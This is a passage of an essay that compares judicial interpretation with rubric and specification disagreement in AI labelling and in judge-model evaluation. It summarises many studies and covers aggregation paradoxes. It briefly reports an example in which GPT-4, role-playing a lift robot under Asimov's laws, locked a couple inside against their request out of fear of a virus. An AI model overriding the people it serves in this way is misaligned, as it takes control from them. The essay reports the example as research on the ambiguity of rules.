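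The figures show that judges considered the same evidence in the same order, but they don't measure whether the judges understood it the same way. In a 2007 case, a city wanted to annex land without the owner's consent, which Oregon law allowed if city boundaries "surrounded" the land. The boundaries surrounded two neighbouring plots together, but did not encircle the one the city wanted. The majority held that this was not enough, and a dissenting judge could not see how anybody would find that reading persuasive. According to Landau, both sides agreed on the principles of interpretation. They still read "surrounded" differently, so agreeing on the method did not settle what the task was.

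The three steps also require a judge to decide whether the text is clear before looking at anything else, and some of the dissents were about that decision. Landau welcomes the greater attention to text but calls the order the method brought "largely superficial". The court had sorted existing rules into three groups without asking whether the rules made sense. It also said its goal was to find the legislature's intention, but it refused to look at some of the evidence for that intention whenever the text seemed clear.

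Legislatures have tried to impose methods as well, and courts have often resisted. Gluck describes three examples, as they stood in 2010:

| State | What the legislature enacted | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Parties may offer legislative history, and courts decide how much weight to give it (2001) | The supreme court ignored the law for eight years, then agreed to consider such history even when the text is clear |
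| Texas | Courts may consider legislative history whether or not a statute is ambiguous | The highest criminal court refuses to consider it unless the text is unclear or would lead to an absurd result |
| Connecticut | Courts may not look beyond a clear text unless the result would be absurd or unworkable (2003) | The supreme court, which had just adopted the opposite rule, repeatedly found ways around the law |

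Texas's highest criminal court considers laws that tell judges how to interpret statutes an unconstitutional intrusion on judges' authority. Lower courts in Texas have coped by looking hard for ambiguity, because when a text is ambiguous they can obey both the legislature and the higher court. In these states, the dispute about how to read statutes grew to include who could choose the method.

Federal courts did have one binding rule of method, the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. All the judges in the 2018 interviews felt bound by it, although most disliked it. In a sample of opinions, three of its strongest critics sided with agencies less than half the time, and less often than the other judges did. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

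### Courts and labelling projects

Most labelling projects have no equivalent of these arrangements:

| | Appeals court | Typical labelling project |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Judges publish reasons in important cases | Raters often give only a label |
| Arguments | Each side argues for its own reading | Raters see the item and the instructions |
| Authority | The ruling binds the parties and lower courts | A majority vote fixes one label and leaves the instructions unchanged |

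Readers can tell that the judges in *Riggs* disagreed about the task because their opinions were published. Meta's moderators had not recorded their reasons, so Meta could not explain why they had reached different decisions about the Arabic slurs. Still, if Leiter is right that judges sometimes disguise what they want the law to be, their stated reasons may not be the real ones. Courts also don't always give reasons. According to Landau, Oregon's court of appeals decides more than 2,000 cases a year but writes opinions in only about 500.

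Opposing parties in court have a strong incentive to find any reading that helps them. If the forum's three-person panel outvotes Ruth on a quoted slur, nobody has to explain her reading to the others, and the person who posted the comment usually has no say. A court hears both sides but has to choose between them, because Elmer either inherited or he didn't, whereas a labelling project can keep both labels.

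## Does writing the criteria down end the dispute?

Writing the criteria down usually narrows a dispute about the task but seldom ends it. Raters who agree on a list of criteria can still disagree about what each one means, how much it counts and how much of it is enough. Detailed guidelines can narrow the dispute a lot, as Röttger's did for hate speech. But many rubrics and specifications for AI systems cover much broader questions than whether a post is hateful, and raters often apply them differently.

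### Unstable criteria and overlapping criteria

A written list of criteria can fail in two ways. A criterion may be worded so loosely that raters disagree about whether it applies. Even if every criterion is clear, several may apply at once, and the list may not specify which one decides the verdict. In the earlier model of a judgment, loose wording leaves open when xᵢ is present, and overlapping criteria leave open the weights.

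In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) developed a test for both problems, to be run before anyone settles on gold labels. They tried it on sentences from commercial documents. Procurement experts wanted to sort each sentence by the reason it gives for buying something: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand, obligation and safety, or no reason. The experts broke each of the three persuasive categories into three yes-or-no criteria, nine in total.

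Five language models answered all nine questions about 4,699 sentences. For each criterion, the researchers set aside the sentences for which every model answered no. Most sentences have nothing to do with regulation, for example, and easy agreement about those would make the criterion look clearer than it is. They then looked at how the models split on the rest:

| Criterion | All five answered yes | Split three to two |
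|---|---|---|
| Perceived quality | 44.9% | 23.3% |
| Brand reputation | 13.7% | 34.0% |
| User well-being | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Mandatory requirement | 20.1% | 38.2% |

Rair and colleagues suggest that quality is easier to judge because writers signal it with words like "premium", whereas readers usually have to infer an effect on well-being. "Mandatory" poses a different problem, which a one-sentence definition might fix. It could mean a legal duty, a contractual duty or a practical need, and each model applied its own interpretation.

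To measure overlap, the researchers counted a category as active in a sentence if at least one model marked at least one of its criteria as met. Of the 1,951 sentences with an active category, 870 (44.6 percent) had more than one. A typical sentence claims that a platform automates data processing, "freeing your team to focus on strategic analysis". That could be a point about efficiency, about more pleasant work, or about compliance, because automation reduces human error. Defining efficiency more precisely wouldn't help, since all three points may be true. The raters need a rule for choosing one, or permission to choose several.

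The 44.6 percent figure uses a loose definition of overlap, which counts a sentence even if one model identifies only efficiency in it and another identifies only safety. The researchers report that the main patterns hold with stricter cutoffs.

Five procurement experts then assigned a single category to each of 389 sentences:

| Pair of categories | Both active, judging by the models | Experts split between them |
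|---|---|---|
| Performance and user experience | 83.8% | 37.5% |
| Performance and obligation | 44.4% | 16.5% |
| User experience and obligation | 50.7% | 14.9% |

The models identified the boundary that most divided the experts. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because there were only three boundaries to compare. The experts also chose categories rather than answering the nine questions, so the comparison tests the measure of overlap better than the measure of instability. A three-to-two split among the models is as ambiguous as a split in any other set of labels. It may reflect different interpretations of "mandatory", or two of the models may have missed something in the sentence.

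### Agreeing on the list but not on the marks

Experts can approve a criterion and then disagree about whether an answer meets it. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks for chatbots and a rubric for each. A rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The criteria were supposed to be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether a response meets them. Independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics agreed that the criteria were valid 93.9 percent of the time.

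Pairs of experts also marked chatbot responses to 101 of the tasks, recording whether each response met each criterion. Their kappa was only 0.589. The two figures measure different things, and the first isn't corrected for chance. Accepting someone else's sensible criterion is also easier than coming up with the same one. Even so, the gap is plausible. One of the researchers' example criteria deducts points if a response "discusses" an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Two tax lawyers could agree that this deserves a penalty but disagree about whether a passing mention counts as discussion. The kappa doesn't show how many disagreements were of this kind rather than oversights in long, technical answers.

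The wording of a criterion seems to affect how much room it leaves for disagreement. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had two judge models apply 931 yes-or-no criteria to answers from three AI research systems. The judges agreed on 78.5 percent of the verdicts (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9 percent of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15 percent of those about enumeration or depth. A rater can count the methods a report names, but a yes-or-no question about whether the report assesses them critically leaves the rater to decide how much criticism is enough. One judge also gave higher scores overall. It gave OpenAI's system 77 percent of the available credit, while the other gave it 62 percent.

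Raters may also revise the criteria as they go. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. Practitioners in the study wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. This complicates the test of having raters judge some items twice. Suppose a rater decides after fifty answers that "concise" should allow for a short example, and later gives one of the early answers a different mark. The inconsistency would make the rater look careless, although they applied both standards with care. Somebody would need to ask the rater whether the first mark was a mistake or was correct under the old standard.

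### Strict and lenient judges

Judge models can differ sharply even when a criterion is explicit. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same rubrics with five different judge models. Each judge rated responses against a rubric, and the ratings served as rewards. On a test of health advice, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained versions scored from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge, so the largest gain was about twice the smallest.

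The researchers then examined responses on which two judges disagreed widely. One question was whether anybody may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that nobody should, but the response concluded that overriding the child could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. The researchers excluded about a quarter of 25,600 responses from training because the two ratings were too far apart, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61 percent of those. Liu and colleagues conclude that the rubric was clear and that the judges applied it with different strictness.

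The judges were given a less complete rubric than that suggests. Their prompt included the criteria but not the weights, or labels such as "essential", so each judge had to weight the criteria itself. GPT-4o-mini may have detected the contradiction and treated it as one flaw among several strengths. It may also have missed it, and a nearly perfect rating for a response that contradicts the rubric does look like a mistake. A single overall rating can't distinguish these two explanations, but a separate verdict on each criterion would, because a judge that detected the contradiction would mark that criterion as unmet.

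Other evidence suggests that judges can be almost interchangeable when the task has an official answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used six judges to mark answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges were two models, each run at three settings for how much it reasons before responding. Differences between the answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2 percent. Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the questions. Removing the criteria and levels but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference to reliability, which went from 0.880 to 0.888 on a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4 percent of full marks.

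So the list of criteria made very little difference in that experiment. An official answer shows judges what the examiners wanted, which settles much of what the task is before marking begins. Most requests to a chatbot have no official answer. The study also had no human raters, so it doesn't show that teachers would give the same marks.

### When principles conflict

A rubric usually covers one question, but a specification has to cover anything a user might ask, and its principles will sometimes conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched systematically for such conflicts. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write user requests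 that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. To make the choice harder, they added versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, a user who has to address the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The final collection had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, one of the models, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favours it. The researchers used these scales to score all twelve responses. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores on whichever value divided the models more, and treated 1.5 as high. For example, the standard deviation is 1.5 if six responses score 2 and six score 5.

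Because OpenAI had published a detailed specification, the researchers could also test whether its models complied with it. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether responses from five OpenAI models did. All five responses failed for 1.1 percent of randomly chosen requests, but for 5.1 percent of those on which the five models strongly disagreed. If five very different responses all fail, the specification may leave no acceptable response. The researchers found requests where answering could break the safety rules and refusing could break the principle of assuming that users have good intentions. Some of the increase may simply be because models do worse on harder requests.

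The three judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 over 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet was the strictest on average. It flagged 48.1 percent of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 36.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.5 percent for o3. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5 percent of responses, which implies that Claude flagged and o3 passed about 22.5 percent of all responses, while o3 flagged and Claude passed about 10 percent. A stricter threshold therefore can't fully explain their disagreement, because o3 would then have flagged no responses that Claude passed.

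In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response outlined one that left both out. o3 found it compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude found a violation because the specification calls for factual accuracy, and it judged that omitting two well-established theories didn't meet that standard. The judges agreed about what was in the outline but disagreed about whether a rule on accuracy covers omissions, which is a task disagreement. In another case, o3 judged that an example of how banks assess loans needed a disclaimer because it classed the example as financial advice, while Claude classed it as education.

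Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the judges' disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversight or error, but this is their own assessment of the cases. The kappa also comes from requests that the researchers designed to be difficult, so it would probably be higher for ordinary ones.

Unanimous verdicts could hide gaps in the specification too. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun at home. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judging process found every response compliant, so training a model only on those verdicts would not steer it towards the more useful refusals.

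### An unclear returns policy

Companies have the same problem with rules they wrote for people. Amazon accepts returns of many items if they are unused, but it's not obvious whether a jacket worn around the house for an hour is still unused. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 return requests built around unclear clauses in Amazon's policy. Combining these with ten kinds of simulated customer made 400 scenarios, in which four language models took turns as the service agent. There were seven possible outcomes, including a full refund, a refusal and a referral to a human.

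All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2 percent of scenarios, and in 13.3 percent each reached a different one. When the researchers ran each model three times on some of the scenarios, two runs of the same model matched 28.6 to 69.5 percent of the time, depending on the model. They take the contrast as a sign that each model interprets the policy in its own way.

The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because four agents are much less likely to all match than two are. If every model randomly gave a refund 60 percent of the time and refused otherwise, any two decisions would match 52 percent of the time, but all four would match only 15.5 percent of the time. To show that the models have different interpretations, you would need to compare pairs with pairs, as with the raters who judged the same responses twice. Borkakoty and colleagues do acknowledge that instability explains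 part of the result.

Two other findings tie the disagreement to the policy itself. When the researchers replaced each unclear clause with a definite rule, scores for following the policy rose by 0.26 points. Pairs of people also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible for ten of the requests when they judged them without seeing any model's decisions.

### Measuring how far a rule divides its readers

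He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, borrow two remedies from law: telling judges how to interpret a rule, and rewriting the rule. They begin with an example in which GPT-4 played a robot that operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After hearing that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, the robot locked in a couple who asked for the lobby. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them longer might do more harm than good. The law was the same throughout, but it didn't specify whose idea of harm to use or over what period to assess it.

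To measure how far a rule divides reasonable readers, the researchers use entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of readers who reach verdict y. Entropy is 0 when all readers agree and 1 bit when they divide evenly between two verdicts. With five readers, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. A reading counts as reasonable if it relies on the text of the rule, has some legal or practical support, and is logically consistent.

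The researchers took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. The original rules were for choosing between two responses, so the researchers rewrote each as a requirement for a single response. Five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations met these requirements. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 percent.

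One dissenter is enough to break a consensus, so even fairly low individual error rates can produce a disagreement rate of 50 percent. If five models interpreted a rule the same way but each independently misapplied it in 13 percent of conversations, they would fail to be unanimous about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵). To reach 85 percent, each would have to misapply it in almost a third of conversations, so simple error is a poor explanation for the two rules with the most disagreement. One of them requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and it's hard to say whether a soup recipe does that. Some models may have passed any harmless response, while others required an actual sign of the desire.

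The researchers wrote 12 strategies for interpreting the five rules that divided the models most. Two, a narrow reading and a broad reading, were modelled on textualism and purposivism, and the other ten came from canons that judges use. Each model judged 5,000 conversations under each strategy and once with no strategy. For all five rules, entropy was highest, or close to it, when the models had no strategy.

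Many of the strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Some disagreement remained even when all five models had the same strategy. Similarly, Oregon's judges shared a three-step method but still disagreed over the word "surrounded".

### Can narrowing the choice of strategies make things worse?

He and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. If you allow fewer interpretive strategies, they argue, entropy can only fall or stay the same, because there are fewer strategies to draw from. This is not true in general. Suppose ten reasonable strategies apply to a case, and nine lead to "yes" and one to "no". The entropy is

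−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

If a developer keeps one strategy that leads to "yes" and the one that leads to "no", readers split evenly and entropy rises to 1 bit. Entropy depends on how evenly the verdicts are split, not on the number of strategies.

A weaker version of the claim is true. A random selection of a fixed size has, on average, no more entropy than the full set, however the strategies are split. If the developer keeps two of the ten strategies at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the dissenting one is among them. Entropy is 1 bit in that case and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.2 bits, compared with 0.47 for the full set. Keeping only one strategy brings entropy to zero if everybody applies it the same way.

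But developers don't choose strategies at random. They might well keep a narrow reading and a broad reading because these are the best known, and these two are the most likely to conflict. A single strategy can also divide models that previously agreed. Suppose five models all read "harm" broadly and classify a cruel joke as breaking a rule against it. After an instruction to read the rule narrowly, three might no longer count hurt feelings as harm while two still do, which would raise entropy from 0 to 0.97. Prescribing a strategy often helped in the experiments, but a developer has to check whether it helps with a particular rule.

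### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy changes the text of the rules, and the researchers applied it to five that had high entropy across the 12 strategies. For each rule, they gave a small language model some conversations on which the strategies conflicted, and it proposed ten new versions. A larger model judged test conversations under each version, using each strategy in turn. The version with the lowest entropy went into the next round, and the process stopped when the gains became small. In a separate approach, they trained the small model to write revisions, rewarding low entropy and penalizing revisions that changed too many characters.

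The best revisions brought entropy close to zero on 5,000 new conversations:

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
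| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition, which probably explains much of their success. Few chatbot conversations have anything to do with torture. Readers could argue about whether a soup recipe "opposes" torture, but the recipe plainly doesn't promote it. The last two revisions still require something positive, so it's less clear why the disagreement disappeared. Nearly every strategy may now pass the recipe, or nearly every strategy may now fail it, and entropy would be low in either case.

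All of these figures come from one model given 12 sets of instructions. Five independently trained models, or five people, might still disagree about what it means to prioritise an action.

### Consistent but wrong

Low entropy shows that readers reach the same verdict, but not that the rule's writers wanted that verdict. A rule has zero entropy if every response satisfies it or if none can.

To guard against this, the researchers asked seven people whether the revisions had changed the meaning of the rules, and selected revisions that most of the seven did not consider a substantial change. Penalising large edits also kept the wording close to the original. But the penalty counted characters, so inserting "not" could reverse a rule's meaning and incur only a small penalty.

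The rule on torture shows how much a revision can change without most readers objecting. Suppose a student asks how a medieval rack worked, and a chatbot explains the ropes and rollers without comment. The response complies with the revised rule because it doesn't promote or condone torture, but it arguably breaks the original because it does nothing to discourage or oppose torture. He et al. point out this difference between having to denounce torture and merely not endorsing it. Many people would prefer the revised rule, since a chatbot that condemned torture in every history answer would be tiresome. But the procedure selected that version because it caused the fewest conflicts. If a ban on mentioning torture at all had caused fewer still, the entropy score would have favoured the ban.

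A developer could guard against this by asking the people who wrote a rule to decide some difficult cases before anyone rewrites it. A revision that makes every judge consistent but reverses the writers' decision on the medieval rack is a different rule. If the writers disagree about the rack, the original text obscured a disagreement among them, and a model cannot find out which of them is right by redrafting it.

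### What judge models can show about people

Judge models allow experiments that nobody could run with people. For example, a test by He compared 12 strategies and a baseline across five rules, five models and 5,000 conversations, which required about 1.6 million verdicts. Researchers can also change one sentence of a rule and have the same model judge the same cases again, with no memory of its earlier answers.

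These experiments are good at finding gaps in a specification. The two verdicts on the homeschool curriculum both come with sensible reasons, so the specification leaves open whether accuracy covers omissions. The gap would exist even if no human rater ever noticed it, and even if the stated reasons didn't produce the models' verdicts. The developer can settle the question in the text before it causes trouble.

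Judge models are much weaker evidence of how often people would disagree. Models trained on similar text may all interpret a rule the same way when people would not, which would hide the problem. They may also disagree for reasons that don't affect people, such as the layout of the prompt. Rair and colleagues warn that their results reveal weaknesses in a set of criteria when models apply them, and do not estimate how often humans would agree.

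Similar levels of agreement don't show that models and people disagree about the same things, either. In Akyürek and colleagues' study, the judge model they selected agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.603 and 0.589). But the model and an expert might disagree mostly about what "discusses" means, while two experts disagree mostly about tax law. To find out, you would need to check whether models disagree with each other on the same criteria as people do. Rair's comparison of boundaries is a small test of this kind.

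People applying a rule may also have concerns that a model does not. Balagopalan's participants, for example, may have been lenient because they didn't want to accuse somebody wrongly. A panel of judge models might not share this reluctance, and would then poorly predict where people set the threshold for finding a violation.

A developer could still use judge models to help choose which cases human raters judge. The raters would get some cases on which the models disagreed and some on which the models agreed. If the raters saw only the disagreements, the developer would never discover the rules that many people interpret differently from all the models.

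## If overseers agree on the verdict but not the reasons, which should be counted?

Which to count depends on what the result is for. Counting verdicts is enough to decide what happens to one item, but it gives little guidance for new items, because raters can all reach the same verdict even when no single reason for it has majority support. Counting reasons produces a consistent set of reasons, but it can overturn a unanimous verdict.

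### The doctrinal paradox

American law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts where several judges hear each case. In one example from *The Many as One*, three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay for breaking a contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
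|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (2–1) |

The defendant wins if the court votes on the outcome, but loses if it votes on each issue and then applies the law to the results. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. It arises even though none of the judges has reasoned badly, because Judges 1 and 2 form the majority on the contract, Judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the breach, and only Judge 1 belongs to both.

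The conflict can be more extreme. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three vote against the device even though two of the three accept each condition.

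### Three reasons for one violation

The same thing can happen when any one of several features is enough to break a rule. Suppose a developer's rule prohibits chatbot responses that are condescending, unsafe or misleading. A user asks about taking a second sleeping tablet, and the chatbot replies, "Relax, most people are fine with two." Ruth objects only to "relax", which she thinks belittles a worried user. Omar doesn't mind the tone and accepts that most people would be fine, but thinks the advice is unsafe for the rest. Lena thinks two tablets are safe but that "most people" is misleading because the chatbot has no evidence for it.

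| | Condescending? | Unsafe? | Misleading? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | no | no | yes |
| Omar | no | yes | no | yes |
| Lena | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no (2–1) | no (2–1) | no (2–1) | yes (3–0) |

This is the logical reverse of the employees' problem. Rogers (1991) points out in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong* that an "or" rule for one result is an "and" rule for the opposite result. A response complies only if it is not condescending, not unsafe and not misleading. A majority of overseers accepts each of those three statements, but all of them reject the conclusion that the response complies.

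The US Supreme Court has decided a case of this kind. A 1992 law made a company that had left the coal business in 1965 pay for its former miners' health care. The company argued that the law violated two clauses of the Constitution, and either violation would have been enough for it to win. According to Cohen's *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, the justices rejected the first argument by 5 to 4 and the second by 8 to 1, although four of the eight only strongly implied that they rejected it. The company still won by 5 to 4, because four justices accepted the first argument and another accepted the second.

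Here, each rater's verdict follows from their own answers about the features, and the conflict appears only when somebody combines the raters' answers. Balagopalan and colleagues found a different problem, in which people answered questions about features differently from questions about a rule.

Either kind of disagreement can produce it. Omar may know something about sleeping tablets that the others don't, or he may have a lower threshold for "unsafe". Judges can also disagree about the test itself, as the justices did in a 1981 case Cohen describes about Iowa's limit on the length of lorries. Five thought courts should defer to the state's view of safety, and seven would consider safety evidence that the state had produced only at trial. Those two positions together would have saved the law, but only three justices held both, and the court struck it down by 6 to 3.

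### Which count is more accurate?

If any one feature is enough to break the rule, counting criteria never finds more violations than counting verdicts, because two of three raters who report the same feature must also both report a violation. But two raters can report a violation because of different features, as with the sleeping tablets, and then only counting verdicts finds a violation. A developer who switches to counting criteria therefore makes enforcement more lenient, even though the rule's wording stays the same.

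Dietrich and List describe an argument that voting on reasons is more likely to lead to the correct conclusion. It assumes that each reason is factually true or false, that each person is more often right than wrong about it, and that their judgments are independent in certain ways. But the advantage can depend on the item. Suppose three raters each judge every feature correctly 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently:

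| | Flags a response with no prohibited feature | Catches a response with one prohibited feature |
|---|---|---|
| Count verdicts | 48% | 96% |
| Count criteria | 28% | 92% |

Counting verdicts flags many harmless responses because each rater has three chances to see a problem that isn't there, and two raters can form a majority without seeing the same one. Counting criteria avoids about two in five of these false alarms but misses a few more real violations. A developer screening for dangerous advice might accept the extra false alarms, but one deciding whether to suspend users might not.

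These figures apply only if there is a correct answer about each feature. If Ruth and Omar have different standards for "condescending", the percentages don't apply until somebody decides which standard is correct.

Some decisions don't require shared reasons. In another example from *The Many as One*, three friends choose between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro's food. Jane thinks the ribs are better but prefers the bistro because it is nearby. Lisa prefers the ribs. If they voted first on what should matter and then on that criterion, they would choose quality and then the ribs. Yet two of the three want the bistro, and nobody would discount Jane's vote because of her reason. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that groups combining preferences should usually count the final choices. An RLHF project that asks raters which response they personally like is in much the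 same position.

The case for counting reasons is stronger when the decision is a judgment that affects somebody else. Philip Pettit argues that a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has democratically accepted the principles behind the decision and given members a chance to contest them. If a forum removes a user's comment, the user could reasonably ask which part of the rule the comment broke. With a split like the one over the sleeping tablets, the true answer would be that every moderator thought it broke some part, but no majority agreed on which.

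### How people can manipulate the count

Counting criteria gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Omar wants the developer to reject the response about sleeping tablets and knows how Ruth will vote. He can mark it as condescending too, even though he doesn't think so. Condescension then has a majority, and the response counts as a violation. If the developer counts only verdicts, Omar can't gain by voting dishonestly, because voting "no violation" would make the result he wants less likely.

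Dietrich and List prove that voting on conclusions is less vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. Voting on reasons is safe if people care about getting each reason right, but not if they care only about the outcome. In the second case, Dietrich and List found that the two methods lead to the same judgments once everybody votes strategically.

Whoever writes the list of criteria can also manipulate the result. If the developer merges "condescending" and "misleading" into "disrespects the user", Ruth and Lena will both mark it and the response will count as a violation, even though nobody has changed their mind about the response. Cohen reports a similar objection to issue voting in courts, that judges could choose or split issues to get the outcome they want.

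Votes on outcomes aren't always sincere. In an American appeals court, the winning side also writes the rule for later cases. *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts* (Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, 2021) shows that a judge may have a reason to vote for an outcome they don't favour in order to influence that rule, which can make the court look less divided than it is. A labelling team could create the same incentive by letting whoever wins the vote on a difficult item write the new guideline.

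### What reaches later cases

A court's decision also guides lower courts, so they need to know the reason for it. When no single opinion has a majority, American courts follow the opinion of the justices who supported the result on the "narrowest grounds". Friedman and Weymark (2021), in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, note that a doctrinal paradox can make it unclear which grounds are the narrowest. In the coal case, neither ground for striking down the law contains the other, since one concerns taking property and the other arbitrary legislation.

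A similar gap affects a model trained on the team's labels. If the developer records only the verdict, the response about sleeping tablets is labelled a violation, and the model may learn to avoid the word "relax", the advice or the unsupported claim. If the developer records the majority's answer on each criterion and works out the verdict from those, the response is labelled acceptable, although all three raters rejected it. One classifier trained on the verdicts and three trained on the criteria would therefore contradict each other about this response, even if each learned its labels perfectly.

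This can happen even when each rater is consistent. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), Kornhauser and Sager argue that a court whose judges each decide consistently from case to case will itself decide consistently. But its decisions may not be coherent, because coherence also depends on how well the judges' ideas of a coherent body of law fit together. The forum's moderators could likewise reach predictable verdicts for years without producing a rule that explains them.

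### Why no voting method always works

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered any method that turns people's yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into group judgments. In the contract case, the questions are whether there was a contract, whether there was a breach and whether both are true. No method can always satisfy the four conditions below and also ensure that the group accepts whatever follows from its other judgments and never contradicts itself.

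| Condition | What it requires | How a team could give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for any combination of individually rational views | Bring raters' views closer together before they vote |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which view | Let one person decide |
| Systematicity | The result on each question depends only on the answers to that question, and the same counting rule applies to every question | Count criteria and derive the verdict |
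| Completeness | The group takes a side on every question | Count verdicts and leave the criteria undecided |

The contract case shows why these conditions conflict. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a statement matters. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "it is not true that there were both" each have two votes, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there were both, since it did not accept the third statement. But then it must also accept that there was a contract, which it has refused to do.

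Dietrich and List later reached an even more restrictive result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. They dropped the requirements to treat all people and all questions alike. They kept the requirement that the group's answer to each question depend only on its members' answers to that question, and added that the group must accept anything everyone accepts. When the questions are connected in ways like those in the contract case, the only method that meets these requirements is to always copy the same person's judgments.

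*Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) observes that a single judge never faces the paradox, because one person's verdict always matches their own reasons. A developer who replaces three raters with one judge model also avoids it, provided the model's verdict follows from its own answers. But the developer then doesn't find out that three people would have had three different objections.

Majority voting can still be safe despite the proof. List showed that it is safe for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the "yes" answers are on one side and all the "no" answers on the other. The group's judgments then match those of the person in the middle. Raters who differ only in strictness can form such a line, because a stricter rater reports everything a more lenient one does and perhaps more. So if three raters each apply the rule correctly to their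 own answers and the two counts still conflict, the raters must differ in more than strictness.

### Should the group vote on how to vote?

In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager argue that neither method is always better. When a court faces the paradox, they want the judges to discuss it openly and then hold a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges would consider whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, how serious the consequences are, and how the choice would affect the management of their own court and lower courts.

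A 1989 Supreme Court case shows what can happen without such a vote. A company wanted to sue the state of Pennsylvania over the cost of cleaning up pollution. It had to show that a federal statute allowed the claim and that the Constitution allowed Congress to pass such a statute. Five justices accepted the first point and five accepted the second, but only four accepted both. Justice White rejected the first point but deferred to the majority on it. He accepted the second, so he cast the deciding vote for the company. Justice Scalia accepted the first point and rejected the second, but he did not defer to the majority and voted against the company. As Rogers points out, neither justice explained his decision about whether to defer.

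Rogers argues that judges should always vote for the result of their own reasoning. Before White voted against the result of his, at least one justice could have done the same in more than 150 cases, but only two justices had, both in one 1971 case. In *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts* (1996), Rogers warns that such votes undermine the court's claim that its members decide by reason rather than arbitrarily. He objects to metavotes because judges would regularly have to consider voting against their own conclusions.

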